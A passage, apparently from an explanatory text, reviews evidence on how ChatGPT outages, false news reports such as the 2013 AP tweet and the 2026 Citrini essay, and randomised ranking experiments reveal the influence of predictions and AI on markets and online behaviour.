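Another problem is that one of her measures of disagreement among investors can rise even when nobody's opinion has changed. It subtracts turnover in the whole market from retail turnover in a share, and its average value is negative, so an equal percentage fall in both raises it. For example, if retail turnover is 1 and market turnover is 3, a 5 percent fall in each moves the measure from −2 to −1.9. A second measure builds on this one, but a third, based on volume that price moves do not explain, avoids the problem and also rose.

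If ChatGPT led its users to trade alike, their orders should have had less in common when it went down. Retail orders did have less in common within industries, where the share of variance explained by their first component fell from 2.5 to 1.5 percent. Across the market, that share barely changed, from 3.2 to 3.0 percent, and orders for individual stocks did not become less one-sided. The large fall in market-wide price movement is therefore hard to attribute to retail investors' orders alone.

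To find out whether retail investors were overreacting, she examined prices after heavy retail selling. Ordinarily, prices kept falling for about 15 minutes and then recovered over three to five days, as they would if the selling had pushed them too low. This pattern weakened during outages, but the difference was significant only at the 10 percent level for six of the seven time horizons she tested, and was not significant at that level for the seventh. The horizons also overlap, as the lags did in the Twitter study.

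Two further tests support her more strongly. When she removed the part of selling that earlier orders and price moves could explain, the three-day difference was statistically significant at the 1 percent level. The outage effect was also weaker for companies with a lot of recent news, where ChatGPT's answers may vary more from user to user.

The result for purchases points the opposite way. In her main test, heavy retail buying during outages preceded lower three-day returns than similar buying at ordinary times. This difference has the strongest statistical support of any in the test and is significant at the 1 percent level, although she writes in her discussion that purchases showed no significant difference. Taken at face value, the result means retail investors bought less wisely without ChatGPT, but it may also be chance, since she tested many combinations.

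### When chatbots disagree about the news

*When Machines Disagree* (Si Cheng, Hu and Li, 2026) connects outages with the content of AI answers. The researchers gave six language models headlines from 2023 and 2024 and measured how much the models disagreed about them. For example, when the cinema chain AMC sold its stake in a Saudi joint venture, four models judged the news good for the next day's share price and two judged it bad.

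When disagreement rose by one standard deviation, returns over the rest of the following week were 0.16 percentage points lower. The usual explanation is that pessimists often find it hard to sell short, so optimists set the price, which later falls. The link was 67 percent weaker during ChatGPT outages. This is evidence that investors acted on the models' answers, because an outage should have made little difference if the models were only detecting ambiguity that human readers saw for themselves.

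Their regression also includes the models' average reading of each headline, but it assumes that this reading has the same effect during outages as at other times. Letting the effect differ would separate the influence of good and bad forecasts from anticipation, as the fall in slope from 0.5 to 0.3 does in the example above.

### Better information or shared mistakes

ChatGPT influences prices whether it gives its users better information or leads them to make the same mistake. In the first case, their trades push a share price towards what the company is worth sooner than it would otherwise get there, and in the second they push it away from that value. Much of the evidence fits both explanations.

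| Measurement during an outage | If ChatGPT spreads information | If ChatGPT aligns mistakes | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading volume | Falls | Falls | Fell |
| Effect of trades on prices, and volatility | Fall | Fall | Fell |
| Shares moving together | Could rise or fall | Falls | Fell |
| Speed at which prices adjust | Slows | No clear prediction | Slowed |
| Reversals after retail trades | No fewer | Fewer | Fewer after selling, more after buying |

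Shared movement in prices is ambiguous because investors may be acting on the same correct information. If many investors learn from ChatGPT that higher oil prices will hurt airlines, airline shares will rightly fall together.

*Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption* measured variance ratios during ChatGPT outages and found that they rose, a sign that prices were adjusting to news more slowly. If prices adjust at once, the variance of returns over two periods should be twice the variance over one. A higher ratio means that price moves tend to continue in the same direction.

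The same paper combines the two readings in one model, in which the first users bring information into prices, but as more people adopt the tool, their correlated errors grow and eventually outweigh the gain. In its data, the improvement in efficiency peaked in October 2023, about 10.5 months after ChatGPT's launch. All eight outages in the first study came before that date, but so did 14 of the 21 in the second, so timing alone cannot explain why the two studies' conclusions differ so much. If the model is right, the signs of overreaction should be strongest in the seven later outages.

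The type of investor may matter more. Cheng, Lin and Zhao found larger falls in volume among institutions, while the evidence of overreaction concerns retail investors. In *Generative AI and Asset Management*, Sheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) estimated hedge funds' reliance on AI by how much ChatGPT's reading of company conference calls helped explain their trades beyond what financial data alone could. After ChatGPT's launch, funds that relied heavily on AI earned abnormal returns 2 to 4 percent a year higher, while other investment companies saw no significant gain. The paper's January 2025 version reported a gain of 3 to 5 percent and used outages to support a causal interpretation, which the August abstract no longer mentions. The funds may have anticipated returns better, but if many bought the same shares on ChatGPT's advice, their own buying could have produced some of the gain.

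Italy blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks in spring 2023. *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (2025) found that Italian analysts then issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts covering the same companies, and that accuracy declined. The gap between buying and selling prices widened, whereas it narrowed in the short outages. One possible reason is that a short interruption mostly removes traders with an advantage over market makers, while a longer one also reduces the research available to everyone. Another study of the ban, by Even-Tov and colleagues, found that investors' holdings became more correlated without ChatGPT, which doesn't fit well with the idea that the chatbot makes investors more alike.

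Studying outages that hit several services at once would address the problem of users switching from one to another. LeCompte's *Do LLM Outages Affect the Stock Market?* describes a March 2026 paper by Lu, Xu and Vulicevic, "Do LLMs Make Markets More Efficient?", that covers ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini from March 2023 to November 2025. The paper distinguishes severe failures of one provider from failures of several, and concentrates on outages that coincide with company news and continue past the market's close. This design is directly relevant to the shrinking drift after headlines, because if language models help investors absorb news, prices should react less on the day of an outage and drift further afterwards.

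To separate information from error, researchers could reconstruct ChatGPT's answers, measure how much less closely prices follow them during outages, and track those prices for several weeks. A lasting influence on prices would suggest that the answers contained information, while a reversal would suggest error, though reversals are limited evidence. Headlines that ChatGPT misread would be especially useful. If prices move the wrong way after these headlines when the service works but not when it is down, the mistake came from the chatbot. Brokerage records linked to customers' questions would show whether people who received the same answer made the same trade, which neither outage study could observe.

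### Herding without a crowd

Laboratory evidence seems at first to contradict the idea of shared overreaction. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, repeated classic herding experiments with language models in place of people. In these experiments, each participant has a private clue about an asset's value and can see how others have traded. Participants herd when they ignore their own clue and follow the others. The AI agents relied mainly on their own clues and made more rational decisions than human participants had. They could still be led to herd when following others was the best choice and the instructions explicitly told them to maximise profit.

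That last condition matters because people who use AI to trade usually want to maximise profit. More importantly, the experiments gave each agent its own clue, but investors who give the same headline to the same chatbot receive similar clues. They can all make the same mistake without knowing what anyone else has done, even if the chatbot ignores the crowd.

How often models make the same mistake depends on what they read. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) gave three models (Luna, DeepSeek and Gemini) a holding of 300 shares and a false headline. Luna sold in 77 percent of cases and the other two in every case. But after one fake tweet about a drug company, Gemini sold 97 percent of the time, DeepSeek 25 percent and Luna never. They also behaved differently when they saw only price changes. Using several models would therefore spread the risk in some cases but hardly at all in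 others.

Models can also pick up one another's opinions indirectly. The survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) describes an experiment in which models copied analysts' ratings that appeared in their instructions. It notes that nobody has tested whether models in live markets mostly copy like this or act independently, as they did in Hansen and Lee's experiments. The CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, points out that if many models trade on the same false signal, their trades can move prices and make the signal look valid for a time.

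## False reports and a fictional forecast that moved share prices

On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Twitter account of the Associated Press (AP), an American news agency, and posted that two explosions at the White House had injured President Barack Obama. There had been no explosions, but share prices fell for about two minutes.

A false report carries no information about the event it describes, so a price move that it sets off reflects the report's influence. In the earlier example, returns were 0.3 times the system's reading of the news plus 0.2 times the published score. A false report is like a published score of 1 when the reading is 0, so the expected return is 0.2, all of it from people acting on the score. Hoaxers create a crude natural experiment, as do traders who place misleading bets in prediction markets. The experiment works only if the report is wholly false and no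 other news arrives at the same time.

The influence here is on share prices. Nothing traders believed could have caused an explosion at the White House.

### The hacked tweet

The tweet went out at 1:07 p.m. in New York, according to ABC News' *AP Twitter Hacked, Sends False Tweet of Explosions at White House* (2013). Silverstein's *Associated Press Twitter Account Suspended after Hacking* (2013) reported that the Dow fell 1 percent between 1:08 and 1:10, from 14,697 to 14,549, and had rebounded by 1:13. MPR News' *Hackers compromise AP Twitter account* (2013) put the fall at 143 points, and the AP's own story put it at more than 150.

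That story, by the Associated Press (2013), adds that the price of oil and the yield on ten-year US government bonds also dipped as traders moved money into safer investments. One would expect this if traders believed the tweet. The agency issued a correction at 1:12, two minutes after the Dow stopped falling, so some traders may already have had doubts.

### The Pentagon image

On 22 May 2023, Twitter accounts with paid verification badges shared a picture of black smoke beside a building they described as the Pentagon. The picture was fake and probably came from an AI image generator. The Dow fell by about 80 points, or 0.2 percent, between 10:06 and 10:10 a.m. and recovered by 10:13. The local fire department did not deny the explosion until 10:27.

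### The tariff report

The false report of 7 April 2025 had a much larger effect. Share prices had been falling since President Donald Trump announced tariffs on most imports on 2 April. At about 8:30 a.m. on 7 April, a television interviewer asked Trump's economic adviser Kevin Hassett whether the president would consider a 90-day tariff pause. Hassett replied that the president would decide. By mid-morning, his answer had become a headline that Trump was considering a pause for every country except China.

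Czopek (2025), in *Trump official didn’t confirm a tariff pause, but markets rallied*, reconstructed the sequence:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:09 | Share prices start to climb |
| 10:11 | A small account on X (formerly Twitter) makes the first known public post |
| 10:13 | An account with 850,000 followers repeats it |
| About 10:14 | Presenters on the business channel CNBC discuss it, and Reuters later cites CNBC |
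| 10:33 | CNBC reports a White House denial |

The S&P 500 rose nearly 6 percent in about ten minutes, according to The Journal, an Irish news site. Michigan Public's *How a false X post about pausing tariffs led to multitrillion-dollar market swings* (2025) puts the change in the market's value at $2.4 trillion.

The title of that last article attributes the rally to the post on X, but prices began to rise two minutes before the first known post. The owner of the small account said that trading desks had been passing the headline around since 10:09. If so, the report probably did start the rally, but through private messages.

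The rally that the headline set off also helped spread the report. The owner of the larger account told *The Wall Street Journal* that the market's movement was one reason they found the headline credible.

This is also the hardest of the three experiments to interpret, because on 9 April Trump did announce a 90-day delay of some tariffs for all countries except China. Czopek found no credible reports that the administration had publicly considered a pause before then, and the words attributed to Hassett were certainly false. But nobody has established where the headline came from, and if it began with someone who knew of private discussions, part of the rally was a response to real information.

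### How unusual the moves were

Share prices change from minute to minute even without news. If a typical day's move is 1 percent and a trading day has 390 minutes, a typical two-minute move is 1 × √(2/390), or about 0.07 percent. The table uses this formula for all three episodes, assuming a typical daily move of 1 percent in 2013 and 2023 and 4 percent in the turmoil of April 2025.

| False report | Price move | Typical move over the same time | Ratio |
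|---|---|---|---|
| AP tweet | −1.0% in 2 minutes | 0.07% | 14 |
| Pentagon image | −0.2% in 4 minutes | 0.10% | 2 |
| Tariff pause | Almost +6% in 10 minutes | 0.64% | 9 |

Chance is not a plausible explanation for the AP or tariff moves. The Pentagon dip is much weaker evidence, since a four-minute move of that size probably occurs several times on an ordinary day. The main reason to link it to the image is that the two coincided.

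### What news-reading algorithms did

Some commentators blamed the 2013 fall on trading programs that read the news, while others mainly blamed human traders. The speed of the fall doesn't show which view is right, because two minutes is long enough for people to read a tweet and sell. DW's *Hoax AP tweet causes panic* notes that the false message never appeared on the agency's news wire. Programs that read only news wires therefore could not have seen it, but programs that read Twitter could have, and others could have sold because prices were falling. In the tariff episode, there is clear evidence that people, including presenters on live television, spread the report, but the role of algorithms is unknown.

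Smaller errors provide better evidence. Von Beschwitz, Keim and Massa (2015), in *First to "Read" the News*, studied a service from RavenPack whose software analyzes articles on the Dow Jones news wire. Within about a third of a second, it sends subscribers a score for how relevant each article is to a company and whether the news is good or bad. RavenPack launched the service in April 2009 and later released improved versions, which it also ran on old articles. The researchers could therefore compare the score traders received with a more accurate one that nobody had at the time.

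Some articles that barely concerned a company were released with a high relevance score. Share prices moved in the direction of these mistaken scores and corrected after about 30 seconds. In the published version, von Beschwitz and colleagues (2020) describe such distortions as small.

This is a stronger test than a famous hoax, because it covers many articles and nobody chose the errors for their effect on the market. Traders, presumably using programs, acted on the scores within seconds, but the test does not show what such programs did on the days of the three false reports.

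### From false reports to true ones

The 1 percent fall in 2013 shows that a tweet from a trusted news agency can move the market, but not how much of the market's response to a true tweet would be due to the tweet itself. Suppose a real explosion would lower share prices by 5 percent, and other news outlets would report it three minutes after the agency did. The agency's tweet would then make the fall start three minutes sooner. Once everyone had the news, prices would be 5 percent lower with or without the tweet, so the tweet would have no remaining influence.

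RavenPack's early software had also missed some highly relevant articles, which let von Beschwitz and colleagues study true reports as well. They compared these articles with relevant ones that the software had scored correctly. Correct scoring raised the share of the two-minute price reaction that came in the first five seconds by 1.3 percentage points, about a tenth of the average share. The long-run price reaction was very similar for both groups, so for true news the scores mainly affected how fast prices moved and had little effect on where they ended up.

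To check whether some other difference between the two groups of articles explained the result, the researchers repeated the comparison for the years before RavenPack's launch, using scores the software produced afterwards. They found no significant difference in price reactions, as expected if the later difference came from traders using the scores.

A signal's influence also depends on how accurate it has been. The scores' effect on prices in the first five seconds almost doubled when their past accuracy in that industry was one standard deviation higher. A false report from a trusted source therefore has influence because the source has been right before, and the same report from an unknown account might have no effect. False reports that have no effect rarely become famous, so the average effect of a false report is probably far smaller than these episodes suggest.

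### The Citrini scenario

On Sunday 22 February 2026, Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, published an essay with Alap Shah called "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis". It is written as a memo from June 2028. In its scenario, AI agents have replaced many office workers, who then spend less. Companies spend the money saved on wages on more AI, which leads to more layoffs. By the time of the memo, unemployment is 10.2 percent and the S&P 500 has fallen 38 percent from its peak. The preface, which OODA Loop's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* reproduces, calls it "a scenario, not a prediction".

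On Monday the S&P 500 fell 1.0 percent and the Dow 1.7 percent. The essay had named several companies, including the delivery service DoorDash and the card companies American Express and Capital One, as Invezz and others pointed out. DoorDash fell 6.6 percent, according to Linas in *The 2035 Global Intelligence Crisis*. Briefing.com's *After Hours Report* (2026) gives falls of 7.2 percent for American Express and 8.8 percent for Capital One. Bloomberg Law's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that this was perhaps the first time a piece of self-published fiction had helped cause a market fall.

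Several other things happened at about the same time:

- Over the weekend, Trump had raised a global tariff from 10 to 15 percent, and on Monday there were reports that the European Union was pausing approval of its trade deal with the United States. Companies that rely on imports fell sharply, including the home-goods retailer Williams-Sonoma (6.0 percent) and Nike (3.5 percent).
- News spread that Anthropic's AI model Claude could help to modernise programs written in COBOL, an old language that many banks still use. Market reports blamed this for a 13.1 percent fall at IBM, which earns money from such systems.
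- Asset managers were already under pressure because one of them, Blue Owl Capital, had restricted withdrawals the week before.

Investors were also anxious about AI before the Citrini essay appeared. Earlier that month, an essay by the AI executive Matt Shumer had compared the moment to February 2020, just before the pandemic reached the United States. Fortune (2026) reports that Shumer's essay received 85 million views. This anxiety could have led people both to share the Citrini essay and to sell stocks.

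The timing is ambiguous too. Sosnick notes in *Mr. Market's Malign Mood* (2026) that the S&P 500 opened roughly flat on Monday and briefly rose before it fell. The essay had been public since the day before and, according to FXStreet's *The Citrini report* (2026), had already gone viral when commentators "suddenly cited" it as the cause. The essay may have taken time to reach enough investors, or commentators may have been looking for an explanation after prices fell.

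The pattern of falls is the best evidence that the essay affected share prices. Tariffs do not readily explain why card companies fell seven to nine times as much as the S&P 500. Sosnick says AI fears had already hit industries such as software, insurance broking and logistics that month, and that they spread to Visa, Mastercard and other financial companies that day. Market reports attributed the card companies' losses to fears that AI would reduce spending by high earners, which is close to the essay's central argument.

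### How an event study would separate the causes

An event study compares a share's return with the return that its usual relationship with the market would predict:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Researchers estimate α and β from earlier months. Suppose α is 0 and β is 1.3 for Capital One. A 1.0 percent fall in the market would predict a 1.3 percent fall in its shares, so the abnormal return on 23 February would be −8.8 + 1.3, or −7.5 percent. If such returns usually vary by about 2 percentage points a day, that is an extreme result. It means something besides the general market affected the company, but it doesn't show that the essay was the cause.

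Researchers could look for the essay's effect by comparing companies it named with similar companies it did not. If the named companies had an average abnormal return of −7 percent and the others −5 percent, the difference of 2 percentage points would exclude the effect of any tariff news or AI anxiety that affected both groups equally.

That difference could understate or overstate the essay's effect. Readers might have applied the essay's argument to companies it never mentioned, so the essay may also have caused some of the 5 percent fall. Brattle's *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (2026) warns that AI news can affect companies in other industries in this way and distort estimates of abnormal returns. But Citrini presumably picked companies that looked vulnerable to AI, and those might have fallen further than others on any day of AI fears. Repeating the comparison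 for the sell-offs earlier in February would show whether they fell further then too.

Knowing the exact time of publication would help less than it did in 2013, because the essay came out while the stock market was closed. Researchers could instead look at the minutes after prominent investors shared it, or after news sites first linked it to particular companies. They would also need the exact time of the COBOL news. If card companies' shares fell after the essay spread and IBM's fell after the COBOL news, it would be easier to tell what caused each fall.

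No one appears to have published an event study of the essay itself. The closest study, Gong's *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026), examined how 31 companies' shares responded to news about Claude's COBOL abilities. Over the three trading days centred on 24 February, the average abnormal return was −6.4 percent for eight companies that service old computer systems and −2.6 percent for sixteen financial companies that use them.

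Gong's window includes 23 February, and the sixteen financial companies include American Express and Capital One. As Gong points out, cheaper modernisation should, if anything, help companies that use old systems, so their losses may partly reflect the Citrini essay or the tariff news. The benchmark is also a problem, because Gong measured abnormal returns against seven technology companies, including Microsoft and Amazon, which fell by 3.2 and 2.3 percent on 23 February. Gong presents the results as exploratory, and they cannot separate the essay's effect from that of the COBOL news.

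### A fiction that contains an argument

The White House tweet was false, whereas the Citrini essay made an argument that could be right. If investors sold because of the essay, it influenced prices whether or not its argument was right. But if the argument was sound and investors had overlooked it, their selling moved prices closer to what the companies were worth.

The published rebuttals mostly attack the argument's economics. Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, pointed out that job advertisements for software engineers were 11 percent higher than a year earlier. It also argued that replacing office workers so quickly would take far more computing power, which would raise the cost of AI until human workers were cheaper for some tasks. Lichtenberg (2026) describes this reply in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, but also reports that the *Financial Times* columnist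 Robert Armstrong partly defended the scenario, citing a period in British history when output per person grew while wages stagnated.

In *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, the economist Paul Krugman wrote that the fictional forecast contained no new facts, yet "may have played a role" in the Dow's fall. He accepted that AI might wipe out some businesses, but not that this would cause a general slump, because lower prices would let other people spend more. The exception would be if the losers from AI were so deeply in debt that they had to cut their spending sharply, and he saw no evidence of that.

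If the critics are right and the essay caused the selling, the affected shares should have recovered, other things being equal. But for any one company, a few weeks of unrelated price moves could hide even a recovery as large as Capital One's fall.

Unlike the White House tweet, the scenario also describes something investors can help bring about, because it includes a collapse in share prices. A 1 percent fall in the S&P 500 is a very small step towards the scenario's 38 percent fall, and is almost no evidence of whether unemployment will reach 10.2 percent by June 2028.

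## Feeds and search results ranked by predicted engagement

Social networks, online shops and search engines use AI systems to estimate how likely each visitor is to click on each item. They put the items with the highest estimates first, where visitors are most likely to notice them, and then record the clicks as successful predictions. Because a site controls the order, it can show different visitors the same items in random orders, thousands of times a day, and measure how many clicks the ranking caused. Nobody can make a similar comparison for the Citrini essay, because 23 February 2026 can't be rerun without it.

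### How a ranking confirms itself

Suppose a video site has to order two clips. Clip B is better, because 15 percent of the people who notice it click on it, compared with 10 percent for clip A. Visitors notice the clip in first place 80 percent of the time and the clip in second place 40 percent of the time.

| Order | Clicks on A per 100 visitors | Clicks on B per 100 visitors |
|---|---|---|
| A first | 8 | 6 |
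| B first | 4 | 12 |
| Random order | 6 | 9 |

If the site's model overrates clip A at the start, it puts A first, and A gets more clicks. Retraining on those clicks keeps A first, even though putting B first would bring in 16 clicks per 100 visitors instead of 14. The model is performatively stable, so the clicks it records keep matching its predictions. Randomizing the order shows that B is better. It also measures the ranking's influence by showing that either clip gets twice as many clicks in first place as in second.

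### A random first vote

Early votes on an online comment resemble a forecast of how popular it will become. Comments with many early positive votes may end with high scores because they are good or because later readers follow the votes. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, separated these explanations with an experiment on a social news site similar to Reddit. It covered 101,281 comments over five months, according to MIT News. The researchers randomly gave each comment a positive vote, a negative vote or no vote as soon as it was posted. Observatório da Imprensa reports that 4,049 comments received a positive vote and 1,942 a negative one. A random vote contains no information about the comment, so it works like the random noise u in the share-price example.

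The first person to see a comment with an extra positive vote was 32 percent more likely to vote for it, and such comments finished with scores 25 percent higher on average. An extra negative vote attracted more negative votes, but it also attracted positive votes from readers who seemed to be correcting it, and the two effects cancelled out. A false vote was therefore self-fulfilling only when it was positive. Positive votes led to more positive votes in politics, business, and culture and society, but not in economics, IT, fun or general news.

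At least part of the effect of the extra votes came from people judging comments more favourably. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, explains that the researchers observed the same users many times, so they could check whether the extra votes had attracted more generous voters. The extra votes led more people to vote, but there was little sign that they attracted a different type of voter.

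Glenski and Weninger (2016) write in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* that this experiment measured the influence of a visible score rather than of a ranking, because the site listed comments by time. They ran a similar experiment on Reddit, where votes also determine an item's position. They randomly gave each of 93,019 new posts a positive vote, a negative vote or no vote, and checked the scores four days later, excluding their own votes. On average, posts given a positive vote scored 11 percent higher than posts given no vote, and posts given a negative vote scored 5 percent lower. These averages are imprecise because a few very popular posts dominate them.

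An extra positive vote on a Reddit comment did not clearly raise its final score, but an extra negative vote lowered the score by 37 percent. This may be because a negative vote moves a comment down the page, where fewer readers see it and can offset the vote. But a positive vote should then have helped by moving comments up, so position is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

### Amazon clicks that would have happened anyway

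Between September 2013 and May 2014, about 30 percent of the visits to Amazon product pages in one large set of browsing records came from clicks on recommendations. In *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data*, Sharma, Hofman and Watts (2015) asked how many of those visits the recommendations had caused. They give the example of a shopper who looks at winter gloves and clicks on a recommended hat. The shopper may have wanted winter clothes in general and have been going to search for a hat anyway. In that case, the recommender anticipated the visit and only made it more convenient.

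The outcome here is a visit to the recommended product by any route. If it were a click on the recommendation itself, the answer would be trivial, because people can only click on a recommendation they are shown.

Sharma and colleagues could not switch off Amazon's recommendations, so they looked for natural experiments in browsing records that 2.1 million people had agreed to share. They needed days when visits to one product suddenly jumped while interest in the products recommended beside it stayed steady. They found 4,774 jumps of at least fivefold and kept the ones, about 90 percent, in which direct visits to the recommended products varied by no more than 30 percent of the size of the jump. On those days, extra clicks on the recommendations probably came from people who would not otherwise have looked for the recommended products.

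Suppose that a product page goes from 20 views a day to 220, and that clicks on its recommendations go from 2.4 to 8.4. The calculation has three steps:

1. The 200 extra views produced 6 extra clicks, so the recommendations caused a click in 3 percent of views.
2. On an ordinary day, 3 percent of 20 views is 0.6 clicks.
3. The page normally gets 2.4 clicks, so the recommendations caused 0.6/2.4, or 25 percent, of them.

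The study's estimates were also about 3 percent and 25 percent. So at least three-quarters of the visits from those clicks would have happened anyway, through a search or some other route.

Sharma and colleagues regard 25 percent as an upper limit, partly because their calculation removed recommendations from only one product at a time. If Amazon removed them all, shoppers would probably search more. Other features of the study could make the estimate too low. The study required steady interest in the recommended products, which favours products that few people want, and people who arrive after sudden publicity may click less than regular shoppers do. E-books were also over-represented.

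A randomised experiment gives some support for the estimate. Recommendations led to 30 percent of visits by click-through, and if they caused a quarter of those, they caused about 8 percent of all visits. Sharma and colleagues compare this figure with the result of an experiment on a Latin American shopping site, which randomly showed recommendations to some of 600,000 users and withheld them from the rest. Recommendations raised page views per user by 5 to 9 percent.

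### Rearranging search results

Researchers outside a company can randomise its rankings too. Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, built a browser extension that rearranges Google and Bing results before the user sees them. For each search, the extension chose an arrangement at random and applied it in about 40 milliseconds, too quickly for users to notice. It recorded the position of each clicked result but not the search query. Over five months, 85 participants made 56,971 clicks, almost all of them on Google.

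| Position of Google's original top result | Its share of clicks |
|---|---|
| First | 43% |
| Second | 24% |
| Third | about 16% |

When the extension moved the top result down one place, that result received 44 percent fewer clicks. In every arrangement, the result in first place received the most clicks on average, so if a system learned only from its own clicks, the data would have supported whichever of these orders it used. But Google's original top result received more clicks in first place than the second or third result did when the extension moved them there. Its clicks therefore came partly from Google anticipating what users wanted and partly from the influence of its position.

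The experiment was designed to measure performative power, the most that a firm could change people's behaviour by changing its algorithm. For search, the definition is

PP = largest value, over all alternatives a, of the average of |z₀(q) − zₐ(q)|

Here q is a search, z₀(q) is what the user does under the current arrangement, and zₐ(q) is what the user would do under alternative a. The average covers all searches and any randomness in users' behaviour. Suppose z is 1 if the user clicks the original top result and 0 otherwise. Moving that result to third place changes its share of clicks by 0.27, so performative power is at least 0.27.

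The true value could be higher, because Google could make larger changes than the extension did and because opposite responses from different users may cancel out in the totals. A small change to the predictions can be enough to produce such an effect because, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note, two neighbouring results swap places once the change in their scores exceeds the gap between them.

The European Commission had faced a similar question when it fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion in 2017 for favouring its own price-comparison service in search results. On pages with shopping boxes, the combined effect of the boxes, advertisements and a move down one place was to cut the top result's clicks by 66 percent. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues use this figure in an illustration in which a rival service gets 80 percent of its visitors from Google, and 70 percent of those arrive when it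 is among the top two results. If a change to the page reduces those visits by 53 percent, Google can redirect 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.53, or about 30 percent, of the service's traffic.

The researchers recruited participants personally or by email, so the 85 may not be typical. The extension also rearranged results one search at a time, so the study measured the immediate effect of a change. If Google ranked results badly for months, users might start to trust the first result less, and Google's performative power could shrink.

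### Changed attitudes and changed clicks

Platforms routinely record clicks, but a ranking can also influence what people think. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, tested this on X during the 2024 US election campaign. A browser extension sent each participant's feed to a language model, which checked political posts for eight features, including hostility to the other party and support for undemocratic practices. In one experiment, the extension moved posts with at least four of these features down the feed, and in another it added more such posts. Each experiment had a control group with an unchanged feed, and 1,256 people completed the study.

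After a week, participants who saw fewer of these posts rated the opposing party 2.1 degrees warmer on a scale from 0 to 100 than their control group did, and those who saw more rated it 2.5 degrees colder than theirs did. Both differences were barely significant at the 5 percent level, but surveys placed in the feed during the week showed effects in the same directions with stronger statistical support. About three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, so they were probably not just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

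In this version of the paper, neither change significantly affected time spent on X or how often people liked or reshared posts. The study may have been too small to detect a real change in engagement, though. Participants who saw more hostile posts reshared 1.07 percent of posts, compared with 0.52 percent in their control group. Still, a platform that looked only at engagement could have missed an influence on attitudes that a survey detected.

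Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, tested the platform's own ranking. In 2023 they randomly assigned 4,965 American users to X's algorithmic feed or its chronological feed for about seven weeks. The results depended on which feed people had used before:

| | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | Rose by 0.14 standard deviations | Fell by 0.06 (not significant) |
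| Views on policy and current events | Moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction | No significant change |
| Hostility between parties | No significant change | No significant change |

Switching the algorithm on also led people to follow more conservative activists. Gauthier and colleagues think this explains much of the difference, because users keep following those accounts after the algorithm is switched off. An experiment that only switches off a ranking can therefore miss influence that has already happened. The studies of ChatGPT outages could have the same problem, since an investor who learned a trading habit from ChatGPT may keep it while the service is down, and the comparison would not count that habit as ChatGPT's influence.

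The difference could also arise because people who had been using the chronological feed respond differently to an algorithm. Only 24 percent of participants had been using that feed, which is not X's default. Randomisation makes the comparison fair within each group but not between the groups.

The two studies also had different results on hostility between parties, perhaps because they changed different things. Piccardi and colleagues moved only the posts most likely to provoke hostility, while Gauthier and colleagues compared whole feeds. The Gauthier study is better evidence of the overall effect of X's ranking, while the Piccardi study is better evidence of how much effect a particular change to that ranking could have.

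### A general test and its sample size

The vote, search and feed experiments all compare outcomes after a random change. Gower-Winter and Krempl's test applies this idea to predictions in general by using a coin flip to assign predictions of 0 or 1. Their formula for the number of cases needed comes from the chi-squared test, a standard check of whether two groups have different rates of an event.

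Let a₀ be the rate of the event after a prediction of 0, and a₁ the rate after a prediction of 1, with N cases in each group. If predictions had no influence, each group would have about N(a₀ + a₁)/2 events. The chi-squared statistic measures how far the actual numbers differ from this. It takes the squared difference between each actual and expected count, divides it by the expected count, and adds up the results:

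χ² = 2N(a₀ − a₁)² / [2(a₀ + a₁) − (a₀ + a₁)²]

A result is significant at the 5 percent level if χ² exceeds 3.841. Setting χ² to that value and solving for N gives

N = 3.841 × [2(a₀ + a₁) − (a₀ + a₁)²] / [2(a₀ − a₁)²]

For rates of 50 and 55 percent, a₀ + a₁ is 1.05, so the top bracket is 2.10 − 1.1025, or 0.9975. The bottom bracket is 2 × 0.05², or 0.005. Their ratio is 199.5, so N is 3.841 × 199.5, or about 770 cases per group.

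Samples of this size detect the effect only about half the time, and roughly doubling them raises the chance of detection to 80 percent.

| Rates being compared | Cases per group from the formula | Cases per group for an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 43% and 24% (top search result moved down one place) | 47 | 97 |
| 50% and 55% | 770 | 1,570 |
| 50% and 51% | 19,200 | 39,200 |
| 0.5% and 0.55% | 160,000 | 330,000 |

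The last row is typical of clicks on individual recommendations. A rise from 0.5 to 0.55 percent is an increase of one-tenth, the same as a rise from 50 to 55 percent, but detecting it takes about 200 times as many cases because clicks are so rare.

Gower-Winter and Krempl encountered this problem when they tried their test on data from ZOZOTOWN, an online fashion shop. The shop had randomly placed recommended items on the left, in the centre or on the right of the page for some visitors. The researchers treated left and right as the two predictions and a click as the outcome. They found a significant effect in the men's data (p = 0.014) but not in the women's (p = 0.87). The effect in the men's data was so small that the test detected it in only 9 percent of samples of 10,000 records and 52 percent of samples of 100,000.

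The test can also go wrong if outcomes take a long time to appear or the records contain errors. A lender may wait years to learn whether a borrower defaults. If it runs the test early, it will have fewer outcomes to compare, and they may not be typical of the rest.

### When random assignment is impossible

Gower-Winter and Krempl use the term "regions of indistinguishability" for situations with too few cases to detect an effect. They argue that if a model's influence may be subtle and experiments would be unethical or too expensive, using the model at all may be wrong unless another method can detect that influence.

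A hospital can sometimes run a milder experiment by showing a model's forecasts to a randomly chosen half of its doctors, who would still make their own decisions. This would measure the effect of providing forecasts, but not the effect of a patient's forecast being high rather than low. The hospital could also randomise only borderline cases, where experts are equally willing to choose either treatment, but the result would apply only to similar cases.

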